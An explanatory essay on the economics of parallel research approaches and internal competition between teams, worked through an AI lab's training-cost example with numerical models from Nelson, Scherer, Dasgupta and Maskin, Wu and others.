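# Parallel research efforts and internal tournaments: what economics says about rival teams in one organization

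## Two separate choices: how many approaches to fund, and whether teams compete

Organizations facing a hard technical problem often have several methods they could try and several teams that could try them. Firms, government agencies and research labs sometimes run such teams side by side, as partners or as rivals for promotion, credit or money. Economists have studied this practice since at least the 1950s. Some of their research covers parallel research and development, and some covers tournaments, where rewards depend on rank rather than absolute performance.

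Suppose the leader of an AI lab wants a much cheaper way to train models. Two methods, A and B, look plausible. The lab has two teams that could do the work and one budget to pay for it. The leader is the sponsor, meaning the party that funds the teams and wants the result.

The leader has to decide how many approaches to fund. The lab could put everything into A, try A and turn to B only if A fails (a series strategy), or fund both at the same time (parallel approaches). The leader also has to decide, separately, whether a team gains by beating the other one. The lab could promote the head of whichever team succeeds first, or it could promise both teams the same bonus if either method works.

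People conflate these two choices because the most familiar contests make both at once. Each new entrant in an open contest adds another attempt at the problem and another rival for everyone else. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) separated these effects in data on software contests and found both, working in opposite directions. More attempts raise the chance that at least one is outstanding, which they call the "parallel path effect", but more rivals lower each contestant's chance of winning and so reduce the incentive to try hard. Until 2008, researchers had analyzed the two effects in largely separate literatures.

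Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) already drew this distinction in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, listing how many projects to run and how to pay researchers as separate questions. They argued that because nobody knows in advance which project will succeed, running several need not be wasteful, unless concentrating the work in one place brings large enough economies of scale.

### The four combinations

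| | Teams share a reward | Teams compete for a reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Two approaches** | One team takes A and the other takes B. Both get a bonus if either method works. | One team takes A and the other takes B. Only the team whose method the lab adopts gets the bonus. |
| **One approach** | Both teams work on A and divide the tasks. Both get a bonus if A works. | Both teams work on A separately. The first to make it work gets the bonus. |

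Which column a lab is in depends on what happens to one team's reward when the other team does better and its own result stays the same. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) define reward schemes this way in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* If the reward falls, the scheme is relative and the teams are rivals. If it rises, the scheme is collective. In the middle case, the reward doesn't change because each team's pay depends only on its own result.

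Economists have modeled or tested most of the cases in the table. Joyee Deb, Aditya Kuvalekar and Elliot Lipnowski model a firm that, much like the lab leader, watches two projects develop and must pick one before a deadline. According to Northwest Education's *Leveraging Internal Competition at Organizations*, they find that competition between the teams helps the firm learn which project to choose. For contests meant to generate ideas, however, Boss, Kleer and Vossen (2017) suggest in *Walking Parallel Paths or Taking the Same Road?* that a collaborative setting may produce more and better ideas.

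Schemes do not always fit neatly into one cell. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study contestants who all pursue the same innovation without knowing whether it is feasible. In one version, the first to succeed takes the whole prize. In another, everyone who succeeds by the deadline gets an equal share. Equal sharing softens the rivalry but does not end it, because with two contestants, a rival's success still halves a successful contestant's prize. A firm can also combine the columns on purpose. Marino and Zabojnik (2004), in *Internal Competition for Corporate Resources and Incentives in Teams*, analyze a company that shares its profits with everyone while two teams compete for its internal resources.

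### Chance, hidden effort and equilibrium

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a working method is worth $100 million to the lab, and each approach costs $20 million and has a 50% chance of success. Leaving bonuses aside, funding method A alone has an expected value of $50 million, or $30 million after costs.

The value of adding method B depends on how often the two methods succeed or fail together. If they are independent, meaning A's failure doesn't change B's chance of success, both fail 25% of the time, so at least one works 75% of the time. Funding both is then worth $75 million minus $40 million, or $35 million, slightly more than funding A alone. If both methods instead rest on the same untested assumption and always succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 50%. The second $20 million then doesn't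 improve the odds, and the net value drops to $10 million.

Correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the two approaches tend to succeed or fail together. It is zero for independent outcomes and one for outcomes that always match. In this example, the chance of at least one success is 0.75 − 0.25ρ. Correlation can also be negative. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that a problem in basic research sometimes has a single right solution path, and nobody knows which it is. One team's failure then makes the other's method more likely to be right. At ρ = −1, a lab that funds both approaches is certain to succeed.

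The arithmetic also assumes that one working method is enough, so only the best result counts. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that parallel projects are most clearly justified when the advance sought is large, the best alternative is uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

So far, the chance of success has depended only on the method. It also depends on how hard the team works, and the leader may see only the results. Economists call this problem hidden effort. If a training run fails, the leader can't tell whether the cause was a bad method, bad luck or too little work. Suppose hard work raises a team's chance of success from 30% to 50%, and the team would want $1 million for the extra hours. A leader who could observe the hours would pay the $1 million. A leader who sees only success or failure has to offer a bonus of at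 least $5 million for success, because hard work raises the team's chance of collecting it by only 20 percentage points. With a 50% chance of success, a $5 million bonus pays out $2.5 million on average.

The extra $1.5 million arises because the lab cannot fine a team for failing. In the model of Fleckinger and colleagues, a sponsor who could impose large enough fines would get full effort at no extra cost by dealing with each team separately. Within that model, linking the teams' rewards through rivalry or sharing therefore helps only when the sponsor cannot impose such fines.

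Once rewards are linked, each team's best choice depends on what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each team, from which neither team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose the sponsor offers $6 million to the team with the better result and splits it if they are level, and suppose a team that works hard always beats one that coasts. If both coast, each gets $3 million, but either could win the full $6 million by putting in $1 million worth of effort while the other coasts. The only equilibrium is for both to work hard, which leaves each with $2 million after effort, less than if both had coasted. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the teams, and it benefits the sponsor, who gets hard work from both for the same $6 million.

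A shared bonus creates the opposite problem. Suppose both teams receive a bonus if at least one of two independent methods works. When one team is already working hard, hard work by the other raises the joint chance of success only from 65% to 75%. The bonus must now be at least $10 million per team to get both to work hard. At $8 million there are two equilibria, each with one team working hard while the other coasts, which economists call free riding.

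Whether rivalry is the better scheme depends on how the teams' results are linked. Fleckinger and colleagues find that collective rewards do better when one team's effort raises the other's chances of success, as when the teams can help each other. Relative rewards do better when one team's effort lowers the other's chances, or when the same luck affects both, because comparing the teams then removes some of the effect of luck. Lazear and Rosen's 1981 theory of tournaments starts from a similar idea. Positive correlation between the teams' results therefore makes a second approach less valuable but a comparison between the teams more informative.

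### Speed, duplication and corner-cutting

Speed is one of three outcomes for a sponsor to watch. It is the time it takes to get a result the sponsor can use, so an early announcement does not count if the method fails as soon as another group tries it.

Duplication is work that repeats what another team has done or is doing and adds little to the chance of success. If Team A finds in March that a data set is corrupt and Team B spends April finding the same thing, the lab has funded the same finding twice. Repeating work to check a result is not necessarily duplication. Dasgupta and Maskin treat independent confirmation of a discovery as a separate matter, and a lab about to base its next model on method A may want a second team to check the method.

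A team cuts corners when it raises its measured performance by skipping work the sponsor wants done, such as testing or safety checks. If the leader compares the two methods on training cost alone, a team can look better by not testing its finished model for dangerous behavior.

An example from Dasgupta and Maskin shows how the reward scheme can affect all three. Ignoring costs, the leader is indifferent between both teams succeeding, only Team A succeeding, and only Team B succeeding, because each outcome produces a working method. Under a winner's prize, Team A would rather succeed alone than see both succeed, and would much rather succeed alone than see only Team B succeed. It therefore has little reason to warn Team B about a corrupt data set, and some reason to announce a result before it has finished testing. If both teams receive the same bonus whenever either succeeds, they are as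 indifferent between the outcomes as the leader is, but they are still tempted to free ride.

### Rivals under one sponsor and rival firms

Much of the economics of research races is about firms, and its conclusions need adjusting before they apply to a single organization. When two firms race, the law and the market determine the prize. Each firm pays for its own work, keeps its own results and decides when to quit. Inside one lab, the sponsor pays for both teams, including any work they duplicate, and has powers that no firm in a market race has.

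The sponsor can set the rewards. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (Holmström, 1998) describes the firm as an island economy in which ownership of the assets lets the chief executive write the rules and change workers' incentives. In *Economic Contests* (O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 1984), the organizer chooses how closely to monitor performance and sets the prize spread, which is the difference between the winner's and the loser's prizes.

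The sponsor can also pass results from one team to the other. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms that start on the same risky line of research. A firm that hits a dead end quietly moves to a safer project, while its competitor keeps spending money on the dead end. A firm that sees no success from its competitor may also become discouraged and abandon a good line. A planner with access to both firms' results would avoid both losses. A lab leader comes closer to that position than any market does, but only to the extent that teams report their results candidly. Teams may hide dead ends if they would lose a promotion by admitting them.

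A sponsor can also move people and equipment between projects, or stop a project altogether. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared small drug developers with large established ones, using a sample of 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Managers with several products in development dropped weak candidates more readily than managers whose firm had only one viable candidate. Large and small firms differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a sponsor with alternatives finds it easier to stop a project.

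Holmström argues that the right to leave limits these powers. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut its computing power in favor of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. This sequence doesn't prove that the cut caused his departure, but it shows how a dispute between projects under one sponsor can end with a researcher at a competing firm, where the old sponsor has no control over rewards or results.

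### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory is useful for showing which assumption a conclusion depends on. In Halac and colleagues' model, for example, a contest that announces every success at once and gives the whole prize to the first winner beats any alternative that changes only the announcements or only the division of the prize. But a contest that changes both, by hiding successes until the deadline and splitting the prize equally, can do better. Halac and colleagues do not expect every detail to hold in richer settings. A model like this gives a sponsor reasons to look for an effect, but does not show how large the effect would be in a real lab.

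In an experiment, a researcher randomly assigns people to different reward schemes, so that a systematic difference in behavior can be attributed to the scheme. Experiments are usually less realistic, though, because participants often work for only an hour or so on a small task, with no career at stake.

Statistical records cover real work, but in most workplaces harder problems or richer prizes may attract more rivals, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of adding rivals. To measure that effect, Boudreau and colleagues needed many comparable contests, the scores of losers as well as winners, and variation in the number of rivals that was unrelated to the contestants or the problem. They found these on TopCoder, a platform for competitive programmers, in 9,661 contests over 645 problems, where separate groups of different sizes tackled the same problem at the same time. Few research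 organizations keep such detailed records. Historians of science rarely record failed attempts, as Dasgupta and Maskin observe, so a count of simultaneous discoveries understates how much work was repeated.

Evidence on rivalry inside firms was thin for a long time. *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm* (2005) reports that product development groups in large organizations often try to solve the same technological problem, but finds little academic research on when this helps or harms. Case histories fill part of the gap because they can trace effects that nobody thought to measure. *The Next Generation*, a field study of high-technology firms, starts from the fact that most projects to develop a new technology fail in the market. Judged by sales, these projects look like losses, but that judgment changes once their influence on the firm's existing products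 is considered. A single case history cannot show how the same firm would have done in the same years without internal competition.

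## When several approaches beat one

In the lab leader's example, a second independent method raised the chance of success from 50% to 75%. A third would raise it to 87.5%, and a fourth to just under 94%. In general, if each of n independent approaches succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Each added approach helps less than the one before, because it matters only when all the others fail. If each approach succeeds independently with probability p, the nth adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the chance that at least one succeeds. When p is 0.2, the first approach adds 20 percentage points, the second adds 16 and the tenth adds fewer than 3, bringing the total to 89%.

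Scherer (1966) argues in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* that a sponsor should keep adding approaches as long as the next one adds more expected value than it costs. Suppose success is worth $100 million, and each approach costs $5 million and has an independent 20% chance of succeeding. The seventh approach adds about $5.2 million in expected value and the eighth about $4.2 million, so the sponsor should stop at seven. Doubling the value of success to $200 million justifies only three more approaches, for a total of ten.

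Lower odds can also justify more approaches, up to a point. If success is worth $100 million and each approach costs $5 million, the sponsor should fund four approaches when each has a 50% chance of success, and seven when each has a 20% or 10% chance. At 4% it should fund none, because even the first approach is worth only $4 million, less than it costs.

The formula also assumes that at least one approach on the list is workable. *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Market* (Comanor and Scherer, 2011) describes a dozen parallel contracts that the US military issued for packing transistors into less space, all of which failed. If each had been an independent attempt with a 20% chance of success, all twelve would fail only about 7% of the time. Texas Instruments and Fairchild then invented the integrated circuit without a contract, though Fairchild's predecessor had tried repeatedly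 to win one.

### Speed at no extra cost, and what spoils it

More approaches can also bring success sooner. Suppose a team takes 24 months on average to solve a problem, and its chance of success in any given month is the same however long it has been trying. At $1 million a month, its expected cost is $24 million. Two such teams, working independently, are twice as likely to produce a success in any month, so the first success takes 12 months on average. The sponsor spends $2 million a month for half as long, so the expected cost is still $24 million. Four teams take six months on average, at the same expected cost.

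When each path succeeds at a constant rate, running n paths at once cuts the expected time to 1/n of what one path would take and leaves expected total spending unchanged. Any sponsor that benefits from an earlier result would then hire every team it could find.

Set-up costs are one reason sponsors don't always run several teams at once. If each team needs $3 million of equipment and preparation before its first useful month, one team costs $27 million on average and four cost $36 million. The sponsor pays an extra $9 million to save 18 months, which may or may not be worth it. Starting teams together also gives up some learning, because a team that starts after another has failed can use what the earlier team found.

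In Scherer's 1966 model, each approach takes one full period, and its entire cost behaves like a set-up cost because the sponsor cannot save money by stopping halfway. Suppose there are ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success. A sponsor that runs them all at once pays for ten and has its answer after one period. A sponsor that runs them one at a time and stops at the first success pays for about 4.5 approaches and waits about 4.5 periods, on average. The chance of eventual success is 89% either way.

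Scherer proved that spreading a given number of approaches evenly over more periods always lowers the expected cost, though each added period saves less. Economists call this a time-cost tradeoff. It is steepest for a sponsor who wants near certainty of success. Running everything in a single period costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading the work over 25 periods when the target is a 99% chance of success, but only about 1.4 times as much when the target is 50%.

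### Nelson's aircraft and Scherer's reply

The best-known numerical case for parallel work comes from a 1961 article by Nelson, which Scherer (2011) explains and criticizes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. In Nelson's example, an air force wants a new fighter and has several candidate designs. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly, and the tests reveal whether its design is good or poor. Each design has a 0.4 chance of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, compared with $100 million and 50 months for a poor one. The air force builds one or more prototypes, then finishes a good design if it has one and a poor design if it doesn't.

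With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90 million dollars, and the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost is then 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88 million dollars, and the expected time is 20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8 months.

The second prototype therefore makes the program both quicker and cheaper. It costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having a good design by 24 percentage points. Because a good design saves $50 million, that increase saves $12 million on average.

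A third prototype raises the chance of a good design by only 14.4 percentage points, which saves $7.2 million and doesn't cover its cost. But a good design also saves 30 months. Nelson supposed that the air force would pay $1 million for each month saved, which makes a good design worth $80 million more than a poor one. On that basis the third prototype is worth about $11.5 million and the fourth about $6.9 million, so three is the best number to build at once. Three remains the best number if each month saved is worth anywhere between roughly $0.65 million and $2.2 million.

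Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out the series strategy, in which the air force builds one prototype and builds another only if the design turns out to be poor, up to a limit of three. It would build 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 prototypes on average, at a cost of $19.6 million, and would still have a 78.4% chance of finding a good design. The total expected cost is $80.4 million, lower than for any of Nelson's parallel plans, but the expected time is longer, at 65.7 months.

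| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Three at once, then three more if all are poor | 88.8 | 45.7 | 134.5 |

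At Nelson's price of delay, building three prototypes at once still beats Scherer's series plan by almost $9 million. The series plan beats the parallel ones only if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. On these figures, however, the air force would do better than either plan by building three prototypes and then, if all three designs are poor, building three more. The second round costs $30 million and takes 20 months, but it has a 78.4% chance of avoiding a penalty of $50 million and 30 months. Allowing for it is both cheaper and quicker, on average, than stopping after three.

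Scherer also objected to putting a fixed price on delay. A finished project yields benefits over a period of years, and a sponsor who finishes late loses the benefits that would have come in meanwhile. Scherer would have the sponsor choose the completion time T that maximizes

∫ₜ₌ᴛᴴ v(t)e⁻ʳᵗ dt − C(T),

where v(t) is the benefit per period, H is the date at which the sponsor stops counting benefits, r is the discount rate, and C(T) is the cost of finishing by time T. At the best T, the extra cost of finishing a month sooner equals the discounted benefit of having the result for that month. With a steady stream of benefits this works much like Nelson's price per month, except that the sponsor derives the price from what the result is worth.

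### Cheap tests before expensive commitments

Nelson's result depends on a $10 million test that reveals the quality of a design before the air force spends another $50 million or $100 million on it. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, considered the case without such a test. If a sponsor can learn how a $100 million system will turn out only by spending the full $100 million, it gains nothing by comparing options along the way. It might pay for a second system as insurance, but otherwise it should choose the option with the lower expected cost, even if the estimates are unreliable.

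Klein's evidence came mainly from about fifty case studies of military research and development at the RAND Corporation. It suggests that early estimates were very unreliable. Of 24 weapon systems that the United States began developing after the Second World War, only three ended up with the engine that planners had first chosen, and nine had three or more different engines at one time or another. Klein contrasted development with building a bridge, where engineers mostly apply what they already know. In development, much of the work is finding out what the alternatives are.

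If early estimates are poor but improve quickly, a sponsor should start with many approaches and narrow them down. Nelson concluded for the Air Force in 1959 that projects should run in parallel during the early stages, while they are still cheap. Marschak and Yahav analyzed the problem more formally in *The Sequential Selection of Approaches to a Task* (1966). Their decision maker starts with a random selection of approaches, pays a fixed amount to carry each one to the next decision point, and drops some each time better estimates arrive. The model solves for both the size of the first selection and the rule for dropping approaches. DuPont's search for nylon roughly followed this pattern. According to Scherer, its chemists made 81 different polyamides in 1934 and carried five into further experiments.

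How long the parallel stage should last depends on how soon tests become informative. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969), which draws on actual projects and simulations, describes a manager who continues two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible. That point may come late. In all but two of the dozen airborne radar programs Klein studied, the costs after the first full-scale test were several times the costs up to that test. Much of the later trouble was with reliability. A sponsor who picked a winner based on the first test would have chosen before most of the problems appeared.

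### How many approaches, in how many rounds

A sponsor can combine parallel and series work by running a batch of approaches, checking for a success, and running another batch if there isn't one. Scherer calculated what this is worth when each trial has a 1% chance of success, which is similar to the early screening of drug molecules. Each trial costs $1,000 and takes a year. A success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, discounted at 6%. For each number of rounds, Scherer looked for the number of trials with the highest expected profit.

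| Years over which trials may run | Most trials the sponsor would run | Chance of success | Expected years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| Two | 174 | 83% | 1.42 |
| Three | 222 | 89% | 1.70 |
| Four | 264 | 93% | 1.92 |

A sponsor with more rounds plans more trials in total but fewer in each year, hoping that an early success will make the rest unnecessary. Moving from one round to two raises expected profit substantially, but adding a third or fourth raises it only a little. The gain comes entirely from being able to stop after a success rather than from learning, because the calculation assumes that a failed trial doesn't change the odds of the next one.

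The exact schedule of trials matters surprisingly little. Scherer showed in 1966 that the cheapest way to spread trials over several periods is to start with a small batch and increase it each time. For 60 approaches with a 5% chance of success each, the cheapest six-period schedule runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17, but it costs only 3.3% less than running ten in every period. The number of approaches per period did affect profit, especially in the early periods, because later periods may never happen. Scherer advised doing the best one can this year and planning again next year with the new information.

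The best number of approaches per period rose with the size of the benefits, and it rose faster when each approach was less likely to succeed. By Comanor and Scherer's rough figures, the model justified 10 to 20 parallel paths when each had a 20% chance of success, similar to the odds for a drug entering clinical trials. With a 1% chance, it justified as many as 200 if the benefits were large enough. At 1% odds, however, Scherer found no profitable plan when the benefits were $7,500 a year or less.

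These figures come from a model in which every approach has the same known odds of success and the sponsor never runs out of approaches to try. A lab with four plausible ideas can't try 200 approaches, and its fifth idea is usually worse than its first. Scherer's 1966 paper allows for unequal odds by having the sponsor start with the approaches most likely to succeed. Trying approaches one at a time then has a shorter expected wait than with equal odds, so parallel work saves less time.

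### When a few results are worth far more than the rest

Success is often a matter of degree. Two methods for cutting training costs may both work, with one saving 5% and the other 40%. A sponsor who can use only one method cares about the best of n results, and how fast the best improves with n depends on the shape of the distribution of results.

Suppose the possible savings follow a bell curve with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of ten independent attempts will typically save about 27.5%, and the best of twenty about 29%, so the second ten attempts add very little. Now suppose that payoffs are highly skewed, with half below $1,000 and about one in a hundred above $200,000. The best of ten attempts is then typically worth about $32,000, and the best of twenty about $67,000, so doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the value of the best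 one.

Profits from innovation look more like the skewed case. In studies that Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations accounted for 48% to 93% of total sample profits.

To see how this skew affects the number of parallel approaches, Scherer ran a simulation he called a dartboard experiment. Each board had 100 cells with payoffs drawn from a similarly skewed distribution, and each throw landed on a cell at random. A second hit on the same cell earned nothing, as when two firms launch nearly identical products. Scherer generated 40 boards, and the best cell on each was worth between $58,010 and $1,065,124.

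A player with perfect aim would throw one dart at each cell worth more than the cost of a throw. At $6,000 a throw, that means 22 throws on average, while players who couldn't aim did best with 50. At $4,000 a throw or less, players who couldn't aim did best with at least 100, the most Scherer tried, even though about 36 of those 100 throws landed on cells they had already hit. So when projects are reasonably cheap, not knowing which will pay off is a reason to fund more of them.

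The results were erratic when throws were expensive. At $8,000 a throw, 20 throws earned an average of $80,650 and 40 throws earned $62,979, but Scherer thought the 20-throw trials had been unusually lucky. He concluded only that when the cost of a throw approached the average payoff, the best number was between 15 and 40.

The dartboard analogy fits a drug company better than the lab leader. The company can sell every good drug it finds, so its payoffs add up. The lab may have room for only one training method, which would make the second-best result worth little except as a backup. Additional attempts are then less valuable than in the dartboard analogy, though still more valuable than in the simple model, where any success is enough. Scherer had made a related point in 1966. A sponsor who stops at the first success never finds out whether a later approach would have been better, so the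 more quality matters, the stronger the case for running approaches at the same time.

### Reasons to concentrate

The most obvious argument for trying approaches in turn is that each trial can inform the next. If method A fails because of a faulty assumption about the data, the team that tries method B next can avoid that assumption. Scherer showed that such learning makes trying approaches in turn cheaper and somewhat quicker than the basic model implies. Running every approach at once is still the quickest plan, so the tradeoff between cost and time remains.

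Teams working at the same time can also learn from each other, which might make parallel work cheaper as well as quicker. Scherer added that a larger program might get specialized equipment or talent on better terms, and that competition might make the teams work harder. He doubted that these effects would usually be strong enough to make parallel work cheaper. Ideas probably pass more easily from a finished project to a later one than between two unfinished ones, and a sponsor can often hire specialists as consultants. He also admitted that there was little evidence to settle this empirical question. The RAND economist Thomas Marschak studied the same question in 1967. By Scherer's account, Marschak's theorems suggested that parallel approaches could produce the usual tradeoff between time and cost, but that there could be important exceptions.

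Another argument for concentrating on one approach applies when a method improves with use. For many technologies, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the unit cost by a roughly constant percentage, a pattern economists call an experience curve or Wright's law. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) reports that most estimates of this percentage lie between 5% and 40%. For minerals and fossil fuels it is close to zero.

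Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts a technology's unit cost by 20%, two technologies have each produced one unit so far, and the sponsor can pay for six more. An even split brings each technology to four units, or two doublings, and lowers both costs to 64% of their starting level. Putting all six units into one technology brings it to seven and lowers its cost to about 53%. The sponsor gets a cheaper technology by concentrating, provided it chose the right one.

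Nobody knows in advance how fast each technology will improve, so Way and colleagues combined experience curves with financial portfolio theory, in which investors diversify to reduce risk. They found three kinds of solution. In some cases, one technology was so much better that it deserved the whole budget. In others, a balanced mix was best. In the third kind, putting most of the money into either one of the two technologies was better than splitting it evenly, and a small change in the assumptions could switch the best choice from one technology to the other.

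Their subject was energy technology, where costs fall as the world builds more solar panels or wind turbines. A research team also gets better at a method by working on it, but its progress may be quick at first and then stall. Nobody has measured an experience curve for most research problems. The argument is strongest for methods that are known to work and need refining. It is weaker when the sponsor still doubts that a method works at all, because more spending can't fix a flawed idea.

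General Bernard Schriever, who headed the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, denied any tradeoff between time and cost. Scherer recalls him insisting at an informal meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer thought Schriever had in mind overhead, which a program must pay every month it lasts.

We can check this against Nelson's aircraft figures. Overhead of $1 million a month affects them exactly as a $1 million price on each month of delay would. Building three prototypes at once then costs $137.3 million, less than the $146.1 million for the slower three-stage series plan. Building four at once is faster still and costs more, at $140.4 million. Overhead therefore rules out some slow plans, but a tradeoff between speed and cost remains.

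Schriever's claim also supports haste more than concentration on one approach. It favors a single approach only if each extra team would add substantial overhead and the sponsor can speed up one team by giving it more people. In their 1962 book on weapons development, Peck and Scherer accepted that adding talent to a project saves time, but with diminishing returns. Nelson thought that a sponsor in a hurry should run more projects in parallel and also spend faster on each.

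### When to persist and when to start again

In the constant-rate example, every method works eventually. But a real team that has had no success after a year has to ask whether its method is wrong or the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies this question.

In Wu's model, a solver with a fixed amount of effort per period can pay to open a new approach at any time. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the solver can't tell which. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a valid one succeeds at a constant rate that is higher if the problem is easy.

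If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is a pure series strategy. The solver puts a fixed amount of effort into one approach, then opens another and never goes back. The solver should stay with each approach longer if opening a new one costs more, and move on sooner if a valid approach would produce results faster.

If the difficulty is unknown, the solver should sometimes return to an earlier approach before opening a new one. Wu gives an example in which each approach has a 75% chance of being valid and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds twice as fast if the problem is easy, and opening an approach costs a tenth of the prize. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06, then on a second until time 2.12. If neither has succeeded, the solver divides effort between the two until time 2.25, then opens a third.

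This happens because of how the solver interprets failure. By time 1.06, the chance that the first approach is valid has dropped from 75% to about 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to about 60%. When the second approach also fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises to about 69%. That difficulty now better explains the first approach's lack of results, so the chance that the first approach is valid goes back up to about 43%. A new approach also looks less attractive than before because it would face the same, probably hard, problem. The solver therefore gives the old approaches more time before starting another, and the effort required before each new start keeps rising.

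This gives a reason for parallel work that is separate from hedging and speed. The solver divides the same total effort between two approaches because equal records of failure make them equally promising. This also suggests that a sponsor should be slow to discard what an abandoned project has produced, since that approach may deserve a second look if several different ones then fail.

Wu also finds that a solver may be right to keep opening new approaches indefinitely. After enough failures, the most likely explanation is that all the existing approaches are flawed, and the solver learns nothing about how hard the problem is by working on flawed approaches. The solver's estimate of the difficulty therefore moves back toward its starting point, and if a new approach was worth opening then, it becomes worth opening again. The number of approaches worth opening is limited, however, if a hard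 problem is impossible to solve.

A solver facing a deadline may also return to an old idea. In *On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022), the solver either works on a risky first idea or looks for an alternative, which takes more time to develop into a solution. An optimistic solver with plenty of time starts with the first idea, leaves it to look for alternatives, and returns to it if the search finds nothing and too little time remains to develop a new idea. Carnehl and Schneider connect this to "false starts", in which entrepreneurs rush ahead with their first idea and look into alternatives too late. More confidence in the first idea can lower the overall chance of success by delaying the search. A tighter deadline can help by making an early search more attractive.

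The sponsor and the team may also disagree about when to move on. In the last part of Wu's analysis, an investor can see whether an entrepreneur succeeds but not which approaches the entrepreneur is working on. Both want success as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur bears the whole cost of opening a new approach and receives only a share of the prize, and so stays too long with each approach and tries too few. A larger share would correct this, at the investor's expense. If the problem's difficulty is known, the investor does best to offer a larger share for early success and a smaller one later, because an approach opened early can succeed at any time afterward. If the difficulty is unknown, the investor also has a reason to raise the share over time, because a long run of failures makes the problem look harder and the entrepreneur less willing to open new approaches.

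## When parallel teams repeat each other's work

In most examples so far, each added approach came with its own funding. A lab leader more often has a fixed budget, so a second approach takes money, people and computing power from the first.

### Splitting a fixed budget

In this invented example, an approach has a 50% chance of success with the whole budget and a 35% chance with half. With a quarter, the chance falls to 10% because a team that small can barely run the experiments it needs.

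| Plan | Chance for each approach | Chance of at least one success, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One approach, whole budget | 50% | 50% |
| Two approaches, half each | 35% | 58% |
| Four approaches, a quarter each | 10% | 34% |

Splitting the budget between two teams helps because each still has 70% of the chance of success that one team would have with the full budget, but splitting it among four hurts because each has only a fifth of that chance.

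If two approaches are uncorrelated, funding both raises the chance of success by only eight percentage points, and correlation can remove that gain. If each approach succeeds with probability p and the correlation between them is ρ, both succeed with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Dasgupta and Maskin use a formula that reduces to this one when the two approaches have equal odds. The chance of at least one success is 2p minus the probability that both succeed. When p is 0.35, that chance is 0.5775 − 0.2275ρ, which falls to 0.50, the chance of success with one fully funded approach, when ρ is about 0.34. Above that correlation, the leader should put the whole budget into one approach.

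A correlation of 0.34 is easy to reach. If the two methods rest on the same untested assumption and are otherwise independent, the correlation is 0.34 when the assumption has a 61% chance of being true. Splitting then gains nothing, even though the assumption is probably right.

### Repetition that helps

Two teams working on the same method do not always waste effort. A method can fail because the idea is wrong or because the team made a mistake, and a second team may avoid the mistake.

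Suppose method A has a 70% chance of being sound, and a team working on a sound method has a 60% chance of making it work. One team then succeeds 42% of the time. Two teams working separately on A succeed 59% of the time. If the second team takes method B instead, and B has only a 30% chance of being sound, the lab succeeds 52% of the time. Here the leader should want both teams on A. The advantage disappears if the second team copies the first team's code, mistakes included.

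Repetition also helps the leader judge whether a result is real. Suppose half of the improvements that teams announce are real, and a second team's test confirms all of the real ones and a fifth of the false ones. Confirmation then raises the chance that an improvement is real from 50% to 83%. The second test is a good use of money if the lab is about to base an expensive model on the result, but not if the lab can cheaply reverse the decision.

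So a sponsor usually wants some spread between approaches, and sometimes wants deliberate repetition. Teams that choose for themselves may deliver neither.

### Why rivals crowd toward the likeliest approach

Suppose at most one method is right. Method A has a 50% chance of being right and method B has a 20% chance. Any team that works on the right method succeeds and wins a prize. If two teams succeed, they split the prize.

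If both teams choose A, each gets 25% of the prize on average. A team that moves to B would get only 20%, so both stay with A. The lab then has a 50% chance of success, when it could have had 70% if the teams had split up. With a shared bonus, the second team would choose B, because that raises its chance of a bonus from 50% to 70%. Under the winner's prize, one team would also move to B if B were more than half as likely to succeed as A, because B's chance of a full prize would then be worth more than A's chance of half a prize.

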